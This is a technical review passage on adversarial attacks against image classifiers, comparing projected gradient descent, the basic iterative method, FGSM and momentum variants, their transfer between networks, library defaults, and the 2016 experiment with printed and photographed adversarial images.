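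However, nobody can compute ρ exactly for an ordinary deep network. The loss measured under attack is only a lower bound on ρ, because the attack may not find the worst perturbation. Training can therefore make this loss small while ρ stays large, so the guarantee depends on how well the attack solves the inner problem. Mądry and colleagues put much of their effort into evidence that projected gradient descent solves it well, mainly that runs from many starting points reach similar losses. They conjecture that no other attack that relies only on gradients will find much better maxima.

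Mądry and colleagues trace the min-max form to the statistician Abraham Wald's work of 1939 and 1945. Two groups had already applied versions of it to adversarial training in 2015, one led by Ruitong Huang and one by Uri Shaham. Mądry and colleagues object that both groups considered only one-step attacks and that Shaham's group tested its networks only with FGSM. Shaham's group reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 on a 0 to 1 scale. But an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey, from which no classifier could recover the label, so the reported accuracy must reflect the weakness of FGSM.

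### Danskin's theorem

Training needs the gradient of ρ with respect to the weights. This looks difficult because the worst perturbation depends on the weights, so a training step may change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, gives conditions under which training can ignore that dependence. For a single image, write g(θ, δ) for the loss and φ(θ) for its maximum over δ. Suppose that the allowed set is closed and bounded, that the gradient of g with respect to θ exists and is continuous in both θ and δ, and that only one perturbation δ* attains the maximum. Then

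∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*).

So the trainer can find δ*, treat the altered image as fixed, and back-propagate to the weights as in ordinary training. The change in δ* as the weights change adds nothing to the gradient because, at a maximum, a small allowed change in δ cannot raise g to first order.

The rule holds in a small example. Let g = θδ − δ²/2, with θ and δ both between −4 and 4. For a given θ, g is largest at δ* = θ, so the maximum is φ = θ²/2, which has slope θ. Differentiating g with respect to θ while holding δ fixed gives δ, which at δ* is also θ.

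Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training does not meet the theorem's conditions, because rectified linear units and max-pooling (a layer that passes on the largest of several neighbouring values) make the gradient of the loss jump at some points. They argue that these points have measure zero, so training should never land exactly on one.

The more serious gap is that the theorem requires the global maximum, while an attack can at best be expected to find a local one. They address this by applying the theorem to a smaller set of perturbations in which the local maximum is the highest point. Training then lowers the loss against an attacker confined to that smaller set, but may raise it against an attacker who can use the full set. Suppose the loss has two peaks in the box, with heights 2 − θ and 3 + θ, that θ starts at 0, and that the attack always finds the first peak.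 Training that raises θ to 0.5 lowers the first peak from 2 to 1.5 but raises the second from 3 to 3.5.

Ties between maximisers also cause a difficulty in the proof. Mądry and colleagues state as a corollary that a step against any maximiser's nonzero gradient lowers φ. Their proof shows that φ rises in the direction of the gradient, but with several maximisers φ need not fall in the opposite direction. Let g = θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so that φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser, and the gradient at δ = 1 is 1, yet a step either way raises φ. Exact ties are presumably rare in practice, but near-ties may be common, since they also found many separate maxima with almost equal losses. A training step of ordinary size could then lower the loss at one maximum and raise it at another.

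Danskin's theorem is therefore better read as a reason to train at the inner maximiser than as a proof that doing so works. The evidence that it works comes from experiments, in which the loss on adversarial images fell steadily during training.

### Starting points, step sizes and run lengths

The attacks in the two papers differ in their settings:

| | Kurakin and colleagues | Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 |
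|---|---|---|---|
| Start | original image | random point of the box | random point of the box |
| ε | 2 to 128 | 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale | 8 |
| Step size α | 1 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Steps | min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) | 40, and up to 100 in tests | 7 in training, 20 in the hardest test |
| Runs per image | 1 | 1 in training, up to 20 in tests | 1 |
| Farthest a pixel can travel | 1.25ε for ε up to 16 | 1.33ε, or 3.33ε with 100 steps | 1.75ε, or 5ε with 20 steps |

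Projected gradient descent can use larger or smaller steps, relative to ε, than the basic iterative method. At ε = 8, Kurakin and colleagues move each pixel by an eighth of ε per step, while Mądry and colleagues move it by a quarter. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues use a step of a thirtieth of ε.

A random start makes longer runs more useful. A pixel that starts at its original value is at most ε from either limit, but one that starts at a random point may have to travel up to 2ε, the full width of the box. The shorter runs in the table are not always long enough for this. In 40 steps on MNIST a pixel can travel 0.4, while the box is 0.6 wide, so a third of random starting values are too far from a given limit to reach it. With 7 steps on CIFAR-10, the share is an eighth. Both shares are for pixels that are not close to black or white. The longer runs, with 100 steps on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10,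 can cross the whole box.

Each restart repeats the whole attack, so the hardest MNIST test, with 100 steps and 20 runs, takes 2,000 gradients per image, compared with 20 for the basic iterative method at ε = 16. Mądry and colleagues use no restarts in training because each image is used many times and gets a new random start each time.

A random start also means that the attack usually ends on fractional pixel values, instead of the whole numbers that the original settings produce. Rounding them keeps the image inside the box when ε is a whole number, but it can slightly weaken the attack. Carlini and Wagner say that earlier work had largely ignored this problem, and their reported success rates account for the rounding.

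### A random start in one dimension

A one-pixel image shows what a random start can achieve. Let ε = 4 and α = 1, and let d be the pixel's offset from its original value. Suppose the loss is 0 at d = 0 and has slope −2 below d = −1.5, +1 between −1.5 and 1.5, and −1 above 1.5. The loss then has a local maximum of 1.5 at d = 1.5 and a higher value of 3.5 at the left edge of the box, d = −4, with a local minimum between them at d = −1.5.

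The gradient at the original image points right, and the basic iterative method moves to d = 1 and then to d = 2. There the gradient points left, so the method returns to d = 1 and keeps alternating between the two points. The loss is 1 at both, so running the attack for longer doesn't raise it. Smaller steps could at best reach the peak, where the loss is 1.5. FGSM does worse because it jumps to d = 4, where the loss is −1.

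A start below −1.5 leads the other way. There the gradient points left, and the attack reaches the edge at −4 within three steps and stays there with a loss of 3.5. This region covers 2.5 of the box's 8 units, so a uniformly random start falls in it with probability 31.25%. The chance that at least one of k independent starts succeeds is 1 − 0.6875ᵏ:

| Random starts | Chance of reaching a loss of 3.5 |
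|---|---|
| 1 | 31.25% |
| 5 | 84.6% |
| 10 | 97.6% |

All other starts lead to the low peak, where the attack again jumps back and forth and ends with a loss between 0.5 and 1.5. A single random start can therefore do slightly worse than starting from the original image, so a careful attacker makes several runs and keeps the best.

The probabilities depend entirely on the shape chosen for this loss. For a real image, the starting points that lead to the highest loss may fill most of the box or almost none of it, and only experiments can show how much restarts help.

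### Who used projected gradients first

Gradient attacks with a projection are older than both papers. In 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, attacked classifiers that score each sample, positive for malicious and negative for legitimate. Their attacker starts from a malicious sample, such as an infected PDF file, and lowers its score as far as possible while staying within a maximum distance of the original. This is a fixed-budget attack, unlike the one Szegedy and colleagues published the same year. Biggio and colleagues chose a fixed budget because a slightly stricter threshold easily stops a sample that only just crosses the boundary.

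Their Algorithm 1 works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective at the current sample and scale it to length one.
2. Take a step of fixed size against it.
3. If the sample is now farther from the original than the maximum distance, project it onto the boundary of the allowed region.
4. Repeat until the objective stops improving.

As printed, the stopping rule would end the attack after the first step that lowers the objective. Biggio and colleagues evidently meant the rule to use the size of the change. The objective can include a second term that draws the sample towards regions where legitimate samples are common, since the classifier's score is less reliable elsewhere. Without that term, the algorithm is projected gradient descent on the score with steps of constant Euclidean length. According to a footnote, the attacker can also keep every feature between 0 and 1, much as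 Kurakin and colleagues later kept pixels between 0 and 255. Biggio and colleagues applied the attack to support vector machines and small neural networks, and demonstrated it on handwritten digits and PDF files.

Biggio and Roli later wrote that others had independently rediscovered iterative attacks with projected gradients, citing Mądry and colleagues. The 2013 algorithm did use projection, but it had neither the sign step nor random starts, and Biggio and colleagues used it to test classifiers rather than to train them. They knew of earlier min-max approaches but considered realistic constraints on attackers too complex for the game-theoretic methods of the time.

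Other parts of the later attack also have predecessors. Carlini and Wagner had already used the name "projected gradient descent" in 2016, for an ordinary gradient step followed by clipping to the range of valid pixel values. They also ran one of their attacks from several random points near the original image, to avoid getting stuck in a poor local optimum. Shortly before Mądry and colleagues published, Tramèr and colleagues had added a small random step before FGSM. Mądry and colleagues' contribution was to combine these parts, run the attack for longer, and use it as the inner solver of a min-max training problem.

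### The mistaken claim that projection was new

The update rule in the July 2016 paper clips the image to the ε-box after every step, so the basic iterative method already includes a projection. Teaching material and research papers often wrongly state that projected gradient descent improved on the method by adding one.

Zhang writes the basic iterative method without clipping, warns that its perturbation may exceed ε, and presents projected gradient descent as the remedy. The lecture illustrates this supposed growth with two washing machine pictures from Kurakin and colleagues, at distances of 4 and 8. In the original paper, these are separate adversarial images made with different values of ε, not two stages of one attack.

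*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), which compares attacks on tabular data, gives the correct formula for the basic iterative method, including Clip. It nevertheless lists two changes in projected gradient descent, a random start and projection after each update, and describes the basic iterative method as lacking "explicit projection steps". Only the random start is a real difference, because Clip already projects after each update.

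The same error appears in software. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.iterative_gradient_method* (2019) has a separate class for each attack, and its documentation describes projected gradient descent as a variant of the basic iterative method that projects the perturbation after each iteration. But the basic method's code already clips the perturbation to ε, and the projected gradient descent code has no random start, so the two classes carry out essentially the same attack with the default max norm.

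Some of the confusion may come from loosely written formulas. Carlini and Wagner describe the method correctly in words, but their equation clips the step instead of the result. A step of size α is already smaller than ε, so clipping it would do nothing, and the perturbation could grow without limit.

### How software libraries name the two attacks

Several libraries distinguish the two attacks by their starting point. CleverHans, an open-source collection of attacks, has a single class for both, which runs the basic iterative method when the random-start option is off and the attack of Mądry and colleagues when it is on. Either way, the same loop takes an FGSM step, clips the perturbation to ε and clips the image to the valid range. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) describes the attack used in the best adversarial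 training on MNIST as the basic iterative method applied to random starting points. Kurakin and Goodfellow, two of the three people who introduced the method, co-wrote the report.

An older version of *Gradient-based attacks*, a documentation page for another library, Foolbox, gives "Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) (without random start)" as another name for the basic iterative method. The current version has a separate class for each method. Both classes have a random-start switch, but their defaults differ for the step size and number of steps as well as for the random start. A user who switches classes, keeps the defaults and gets a stronger attack therefore cannot attribute the improvement to the random start alone.

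The default settings vary widely:

| Library and attack | Start | Steps | α as a share of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans, projected gradient descent | random | 10 | 1/6 |
| Foolbox, basic iterative method | original image | 10 | 1/5 |
| Foolbox, projected gradient descent | random | 40 | 1/30 |
| MindSpore, basic iterative method | original image | 5 | 1/3 |
| MindSpore, projected gradient descent | original image | 5 | 1/3 |

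An attack called "PGD" therefore may or may not start from a random point. Captum, a library for interpreting neural networks, starts its PGD attack at the original image unless the user asks for a random start. The SecML-Torch tutorial *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks* credits the algorithm to Mądry and colleagues but turns off the random start, so it runs the basic iterative method.

Different implementations of the same attack may give different results even with identical settings. The SecML-Torch tutorial runs its attack through three implementations on the same five CIFAR-10 images. In the targeted version, two of them succeed on all five images and the third on only one. Five images are too few to rank the implementations, but the attack has no random start, so differences in the starting point cannot explain the gap. Papernot and colleagues ask researchers to report the library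 version and the value of every attack parameter, because high accuracy under attack can mean either a robust network or a weak implementation of the attack.

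## Digital experiments: success on the attacked network and transfer to others

In their July 2016 paper, Kurakin and colleagues compared FGSM, the basic iterative method and the iterative least-likely class method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The attacker had the weights of the Inception v3 network, and ε ranged from 2 to 128. For each attack, they plotted the network's top-1 and top-5 accuracy against ε, with accuracy on clean images as the baseline.

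### Three attacks on one network

At ε = 2, the smallest budget, FGSM halves top-1 accuracy and lowers top-5 accuracy by about 40%. Accuracy then stays roughly level until ε = 32. The basic iterative method lowers accuracy further than FGSM while ε is below 48, but it stops improving as ε grows. The least-likely class method makes the network misclassify most images even at small ε.

The same authors' November paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, has exact figures for ordinarily trained Inception v3 networks, again on all 50,000 images. The top-1 accuracies are:

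| Attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| One-step least-likely class | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The FGSM row comes from a network that had trained for fewer steps, which is probably why its clean accuracy is lower. A single step towards the least likely class reduces top-1 accuracy about as much as the basic iterative method does, but their effects on top-5 accuracy differ. At ε = 16, top-5 accuracy is 57.2% after the single step and 28.8% after the basic iterative method.

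At ε = 16, the basic iterative method leaves a quarter of the images correctly classified, which is odd because the attacker has the weights and takes 20 steps. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, ran the same method against Inception v3 with the same ε and ten steps, and it succeeded on all 1,000 of their images. When they varied ε with α fixed at 1, as in the original settings, success soon reached 100%. The plateau therefore probably comes from something in the 2016 set-up rather than the method, though the exact cause is unclear. In the 2016 results, top-1 and top-5 accuracy are only three points apart at ε = 16, so when the true class stayed among the top five, it nearly always stayed first. The attack seems to have had little effect on those images.

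Above ε = 32, accuracy under FGSM starts to fall again. FGSM catches up with the basic iterative method at about ε = 48, largely because it is destroying the image. At ε = 128 accuracy is almost zero, but people cannot recognise the pictures either, so this does not count as a success for the attack. FGSM then moves pixel values by half of the whole range. A dark value of 60 becomes 0 or 188, and a bright value of 200 becomes 72 or 255, so a dark pixel can end up much lighter than a bright one. An iterated attack can move a pixel back when its gradient changes sign, which leaves more of the picture intact.

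### Transfer between four Inception networks

The November paper also measured transfer. Kurakin and colleagues used four networks, each trained from scratch:

- **A and B** are both Inception v3, with different random initial weights and a different order of training images.
- **C** is Inception v3 with another activation function, the exponential linear unit, in place of the ReLU.
- **D** is Inception v4.

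They made adversarial images from 1,000 randomly chosen photographs on one network, the source, with ε = 16, and showed them to the others. Their transfer rate counts only images that the source classified correctly when clean and incorrectly after the attack. It is the share of these that the other network also misclassifies. For images made on A and shown to B, the results were:

| | FGSM | Basic iterative method | Iterative least-likely class |
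|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 error on A | 65% | 78% | 100% |
| Transfer rate to B, top-1 | 56% | 46% | 13% |
| Top-1 error on B | 52% | 51% | 32% |
| Top-5 error on A | 46% | 76% | 94% |
| Transfer rate to B, top-5 | 50% | 15% | 8% |
| Top-5 error on B | 28% | 17% | 12% |

The attacks' ranking by transfer rate to B is the reverse of their ranking by success on A. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that the better an attack fools its source network, the worse it might transfer. They concluded that single-step attacks are the best choice for black-box attackers.

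This result is weaker in terms of absolute error. FGSM and the basic iterative method cause almost the same top-1 error on B, although their transfer rates differ by ten points, because the basic iterative method's lower rate applies to a larger number of images that fool A. About 22% of images are misclassified when clean, so FGSM produces new errors on A for roughly 43 images in 100 and the basic iterative method for 56. Multiplying by the transfer rates gives about 24 images in 100 that fool both networks with FGSM and 26 with the basic iterative method.

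An attacker who can test images on their own network and discard the failures should look at the transfer rate, while one who has to use every image should look at the error on the target network.

The basic iterative method also does best on the pair A to B. FGSM causes higher top-1 error than the iterative method on all twelve ordered pairs of different networks, by one to ten points and by 4.6 on average. With 1,000 images, each error rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the one-point gap on A to B could be due to chance, but the other pairs suggest that FGSM has a small real advantage.

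FGSM's advantage is larger in top-5 error, between 6 and 12 points. Clean images have a top-5 error of about 6%, so FGSM adds about 22 points on B, while the basic iterative method adds only about 11. The iterated images often push the true class out of first place on B but not out of the top five.

The least-likely class method transfers poorly by every measure. It raises B's top-1 error by only about ten percentage points over clean images. Even the 13% transfer rate is somewhat inflated, because the definition does not require B to have classified the clean image correctly.

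Kurakin and colleagues offer a possible explanation, which they did not test, that iterative methods may overfit to the source network's weights. A model can fit its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. Similarly, each further gradient adapts the image to the source network's loss surface, including features that other networks do not share.

### Why transfer research still uses the name I-FGSM

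Researchers who study transfer still call the basic iterative method I-FGSM, and most of their attacks modify it. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) explain in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* why projected gradient descent did not replace it. The random start in projected gradient descent is useful because the attacker can retry after a failure, but tests of transfer allow only one attempt on the target network.

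A random start can also reduce transfer. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared I-FGSM with projected gradient descent, using ε = 16 and ten steps. When they made the images on Inception v3, 27.5% of the I-FGSM images fooled Inception v4, compared with 18.9% of the projected gradient descent images. Their description implies that both attacks used steps of ε/10, so a pixel could move at most 16 units in total. The range allowed for each pixel is 32 units wide, so some of the initial noise would remain in the final image.

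The difference between the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent nearly disappears in longer runs. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, used 100 steps of one unit each with ε = 8, enough to cross the box of allowed changes six times. Projected gradient descent did slightly worse in most cases.

Papers on transfer attacks usually set the step size to α = ε/T, where T is the number of steps. No pixel can then change by more than ε in total, so *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) defines I-FGSM without clipping to that limit.

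### Momentum

Dong and colleagues describe the choice between FGSM and I-FGSM as a dilemma. FGSM "underfits" the source network because the linear approximation fails over a long step, while I-FGSM "overfits" because it follows each new gradient greedily into a poor local maximum. Their remedy, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), takes its direction from a running sum of past gradients. Starting from g₀ = 0 and X₀ = X, it repeats

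gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓJ(Xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(Xₜ, y)‖₁,

Xₜ₊₁ = Xₜ + α sign(gₜ₊₁).

The norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and the decay factor μ sets how much of the old sum the attack keeps. Dividing by the norm prevents a few large gradients from determining the sign of the sum. The method is I-FGSM when μ = 0. With μ = 1, all the gradients so far count equally, and this value gave the best transfer when Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2.

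In the two-pixel example with loss d₁ + 3d₂ − d₂², five steps with momentum (μ = 1, α = 1) move the second pixel to 1, 2, 3, 3 and then 2. I-FGSM turns back as soon as it passes the peak at 1.5, but momentum carries the pixel on to 3 before the newer gradients outweigh the older ones. Both attacks end with a loss of 6, so momentum doesn't improve the result here. On a loss with many small peaks, however, it can carry the attack past a peak that exists only in the source network.

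Dong and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 images that all their networks classified correctly when clean, so that every error counts as a success for the attack. With ε = 16, ten steps for the iterated attacks and Inception v3 as the source, the success rates on undefended networks were:

| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
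| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| I-FGSM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

In this table, momentum at least doubles the transfer of I-FGSM and requires no extra gradient computations. FGSM also transfers better than I-FGSM here, but there are exceptions with other source networks. For example, images made on Inception v4 fooled Inception v3 in 35.8% of cases with I-FGSM and 32.7% with FGSM. All three attacks were much less successful against networks trained on adversarial images.

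Dong and colleagues also found that momentum made successive perturbations point in more similar directions. They think this helps the attack escape regions where only the source network makes mistakes. They also mention that steadier directions cancel less, so the final perturbation has a greater Euclidean length, which alone may improve transfer.

Their experiments with several source networks support the overfitting explanation more directly. They averaged the logits of three networks, attacked the average, and tested the images on a held-out fourth network. With Inception v3 held out, FGSM succeeded on 45.7% of images, I-FGSM on 72.1% and MI-FGSM on 87.9%. I-FGSM did better than FGSM on the held-out network in all four such experiments. An image made to fool three networks depends less on the peculiarities of any one of them, so the extra steps also help it fool a fourth. Momentum attacks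 on combined networks won both the untargeted and the targeted attack contests at the NIPS 2017 machine learning conference.

### Too many steps or too little movement

Studies disagree on whether more steps reduce transfer, as they should if iteration causes overfitting. Dong and colleagues found that the transfer of I-FGSM fell gradually as they raised the number of steps from 1 to 10. Zhang and colleagues, using ResNet-50 as the source and ε = 16, found that transfer improved when they increased either the number of steps or the step size and held the other fixed. In their tests, I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM when given enough steps.

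The two results are compatible, because Dong and colleagues set α = ε/T, so adding steps makes each one smaller and a pixel can still move only ε in total. A single step moves every pixel by the full ε, but over ten steps any pixel whose gradient changes sign moves less than that, which makes the perturbation smaller. Zhang and colleagues kept the step size fixed, so more steps allowed more movement, and they found that transfer rose with the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Length cannot be the only factor, however, since I-FGSM still overtook FGSM in transfer, even though FGSM already moves every pixel as far as it can.

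With 20 steps of 4 units, I-FGSM images made on ResNet-50 fooled four other convolutional networks in 75% to 85% of cases, but Inception v3 in only 34.8%. These rates are much higher than those of Dong and colleagues, although the networks also differ. A larger step is not always better, and *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) reports that the best step size and number of steps vary from attack to attack.

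Zhang and colleagues also recorded the rank of the true class after the attack, from 1 to 1,000, which avoids choosing between top-1 and top-5. With 20 steps of one unit, the settings Kurakin and colleagues used at ε = 16, the true class fell only to about 15th place on average on the other networks. With larger steps, it fell to about 40th on average. With an average of 15th place, the true class could still be among the first five on many images, so small steps may partly explain why the basic iterative method did badly in top-5 transfer in 2016.

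The claim that iterated attacks transfer worse thus holds for short runs of small steps on a single source network, but not for iteration in general.

### Plain I-FGSM in the 2026 benchmarks

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. For untargeted attacks they used ResNet-50 as the usual source, with ε = 16 and ten steps of 1.6 units. Success rates for five of the attacks, with means calculated here over the seven undefended target networks, are:

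| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Mean of seven targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 28.5% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 34.3% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.5% |

ViT is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. MEF searches for flat maxima, where the loss stays high everywhere around the image, so a network with a slightly different loss surface is likely to misclassify the image too. OPS combines many transformations of the image with random perturbations. Both use gradients from several points at each step, so attacks with the same number of steps can require different amounts of computation.

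I-FGSM has the lowest average success rate of the 27 gradient-based attacks in the benchmark, 27.7%, compared with 30.3% for FGSM and 38.3% for MI-FGSM. These averages include the source network and five defences. I-FGSM's low average is partly due to the settings, since ten steps of 1.6 units can change a pixel by ε only if they all go in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues used the same source architecture and budget but more and larger steps, and measured success rates of 76.4% on a version of VGG-16 and 34.8% on Inception v3, about twice the benchmark's rates.

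Letting pixels move further does not help much against networks of a very different design. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, ran projected gradient descent on ResNet-50 with ten steps of ε/4, which let a pixel travel 2.5ε. At ε = 16, the images fooled two transformers and ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, only 6.2% of the time on average. Li and colleagues found something similar when they ran I-FGSM on ResNet-50 for 100 steps at ε = 8. The other networks, which had all classified the clean photographs correctly, still averaged 87.8% accuracy on the altered versions.

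The high rates of the newer attacks also depend on the large perturbation budget. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues reduced ε from 16 to 4, the average success of OPS on the same three networks fell from 71.9% to 14.3%, and that of projected gradient descent from 6.2% to 2.8%. When they kept ε at 16 but required the attacks to produce a particular wrong class, OPS succeeded 11.7% of the time and projected gradient descent never did. They argue that untargeted tests at ε = 16 overstate how far networks share weaknesses, because a perturbation of that size can cause errors simply by degrading the picture.

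The choice of source network can affect transfer more than the choice of attack. In the same experiments at ε = 16, projected gradient descent averaged 78.5% success on four undefended networks when the source was a transformer trained on adversarial images, which is higher than OPS achieved from an ordinary ResNet-50.

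## The 2016 experiment with printed and photographed images

All the attacks described so far produce an image file that goes straight into a network. A robot or a phone app gets its images from a camera, so an attacker can choose what to put in front of the lens but cannot set individual pixel values. Kurakin and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew whether adversarial images would still fool a network when photographed. They printed adversarial images on paper, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the photographs to the network. They credit Dileep George with an earlier, less systematic observation that photographs of another kind of picture also fooled networks. Those pictures show nothing recognisable, but networks still assign them to a class.

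### From file to photograph

The network was Inception v3, and the attacker knew its weights. For each attack, and for each ε of 2, 4, 8 and 16, the procedure was as follows:

1. The researchers arranged several pairs of clean and adversarial images on a page, put a QR code in each corner, and saved the page as a PNG file, a format that loses no detail.
2. They converted the pages to PDF and printed them at 600 dots per inch on a Ricoh MP C5503, an ordinary office printer, which scaled each page to fit the sheet.
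3. They photographed each sheet by hand with a Nexus 5x phone.
4. A program found the four QR codes, warped the photo until the codes sat at preset positions, and cut out each picture as a square of the original size.
5. The network classified both the original files and the cropped photos.

If the program missed any of the four codes, it discarded the whole photo. This usually cost 3% to 6% of the images.

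The researchers took all the photos in normal indoor light, with the camera pointed roughly straight at the page. They did not carefully control the lighting, camera angle or distance. They wanted some variation because it might ruin perturbations that depend on exact pixel values.

Kurakin and colleagues also did not adapt their attacks to the camera. They computed the gradients from the network alone, without modelling the printer, the paper or the lens. Mahmood Sharif and colleagues, who printed adversarial patterns on glasses frames at about the same time, designed theirs to survive printing. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that their success rates are a lower bound on what an attack designed for the camera could achieve. That is reasonable for the same printer, phone and viewing conditions, but even a specialised attack might do worse under harder conditions.

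### The destruction rate

To measure how many adversarial images stop working, the paper introduces the destruction rate. Let C(X) be 1 if the network gives image X its true class and 0 otherwise. Write Xₖ for the k-th clean image, X′ₖ for its adversarial version, and T for a transformation such as printing and photographing. The destruction rate is

d = Σₖ C(Xₖ)(1 − C(X′ₖ)) C(T(X′ₖ)) / Σₖ C(Xₖ)(1 − C(X′ₖ)).

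The destruction rate is the fraction of adversarial images that the network classifies correctly after the transformation. It includes only images that the network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. If 50 images meet this condition and the network classifies the photos of 20 of them correctly, the destruction rate is 40%.

A low destruction rate does not always mean that the perturbation survived. If T turned every picture into a uniform grey square, the network would misclassify nearly all of them, and d would be close to zero even though the perturbation was gone. A poor photograph has the same effect to a lesser degree. Interpreting destruction rates therefore also requires the network's accuracy on photos of clean images, and printing the images in pairs made that comparison possible.

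The formula also counts an adversarial image as surviving if its photo gets any wrong label. Lindsey Kuper (2016), in *Thoughts on "Adversarial examples in the physical world"*, asked whether the network makes the same mistake on the photo as on the image file, and found no answer in the paper. This question matters most for the least-likely class method, which aims for one particular label.

### Random images and preselected images

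The researchers ran two experiments, with 102 images each, for every combination of attack and ε. In one, the average case, they picked the images at random to estimate how often an attacker succeeds on a picture that someone else has chosen.

In the prefiltered case, the attacker chooses the picture. The researchers kept only images that the network classified correctly when clean and for which the adversarial file caused both a top-1 and a top-5 error. They also required the network to give its top prediction a probability of at least 0.8. An attacker who has the weights can run all these checks before printing anything.

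At ε = 16, the largest budget, the top-1 results were:

| | FGSM | Basic iterative method | Iterative least-likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average case** | | | |
| Accuracy on clean files | 85.3% | 81.4% | 79.4% |
| Accuracy on clean photos | 79.8% | 72.9% | 71.1% |
| Accuracy on adversarial files | 36.3% | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| Accuracy on adversarial photos | 36.4% | 49.0% | 60.0% |
| Destruction rate | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |
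| **Prefiltered case** | | | |
| Accuracy on clean photos | 81.8% | 93.3% | 95.8% |
| Accuracy on adversarial photos | 5.1% | 60.0% | 87.5% |
| Destruction rate | 5.1% | 60.0% | 87.5% |

In the prefiltered case, the last two rows are the same because every adversarial file fooled the network, so any correct label on a photo means an attack failed.

On the digital image files, the least-likely class method was by far the strongest attack, followed by the basic iterative method and then FGSM. Printing and photographing the images reversed this order.

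The network's accuracy on FGSM images was almost the same before the photo (36.3%) and after it (36.4%), but the labels of individual images changed. The destruction rate of 12.5% shows that some images were labelled incorrectly as files and correctly as photos. About as many must have changed from correct to incorrect.

### How much of the error comes from the attack

Kurakin and colleagues conclude from the FGSM result that an attacker using ε = 16 could expect the network to misclassify about two thirds of the photos. The table supports this figure, but the network also misclassified 20% of the clean photos in the same experiment. Most of those errors were not caused by printing, since the network misclassified 15% of the clean image files.

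The difference in accuracy between clean and adversarial photos is a better estimate of what the attack added:

| Fall in accuracy from clean to adversarial photos, ε = 16 | FGSM | Basic iterative method | Iterative least-likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average case | 43 points | 24 points | 11 points |
| Prefiltered case | 77 points | 33 points | 8 points |

By this measure, FGSM and the basic iterative method clearly still work after the images are printed and photographed. The evidence for the least-likely class method is weak, because with about 100 images a difference of 8 or 11 points could be partly or entirely due to chance. In the prefiltered test, the network misclassified only 12.5% of this method's photos, so at most one in eight can have received the intended label.

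The researchers printed clean and adversarial images but no control images with random noise of the same size, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the adversarial pattern from that of a slightly noisier print. Random noise had little effect in earlier digital tests and probably explains little here, but at ε = 16 the change is large enough to be visible.

### Smaller perturbations

The top-1 destruction rates for all four budgets were:

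| ε | FGSM, average | Basic iterative, average | Least-likely, average | FGSM, prefiltered | Basic iterative, prefiltered | Least-likely, prefiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% | 5.1% | 60.0% | 87.5% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% | 14.6% | 64.7% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% | 32.4% | 77.5% | 91.9% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% | 49.5% | 80.8% | 93.1% |

Smaller perturbations mostly survive less well. FGSM's destruction rate depends on ε the most. In the prefiltered case, it rises from 5% at ε = 16 to almost 50% at ε = 2, while the least-likely class method's rate stays close to 90% throughout.

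In every row of the table, FGSM images also survive best and least-likely class images worst, in both cases. This consistency matters because the individual figures are imprecise. An accuracy near 50%, measured on 102 images, has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Every average-case experiment used a new random set of images, and the same network's accuracy on the clean files ranged from 71.6% to 85.3% across these sets.

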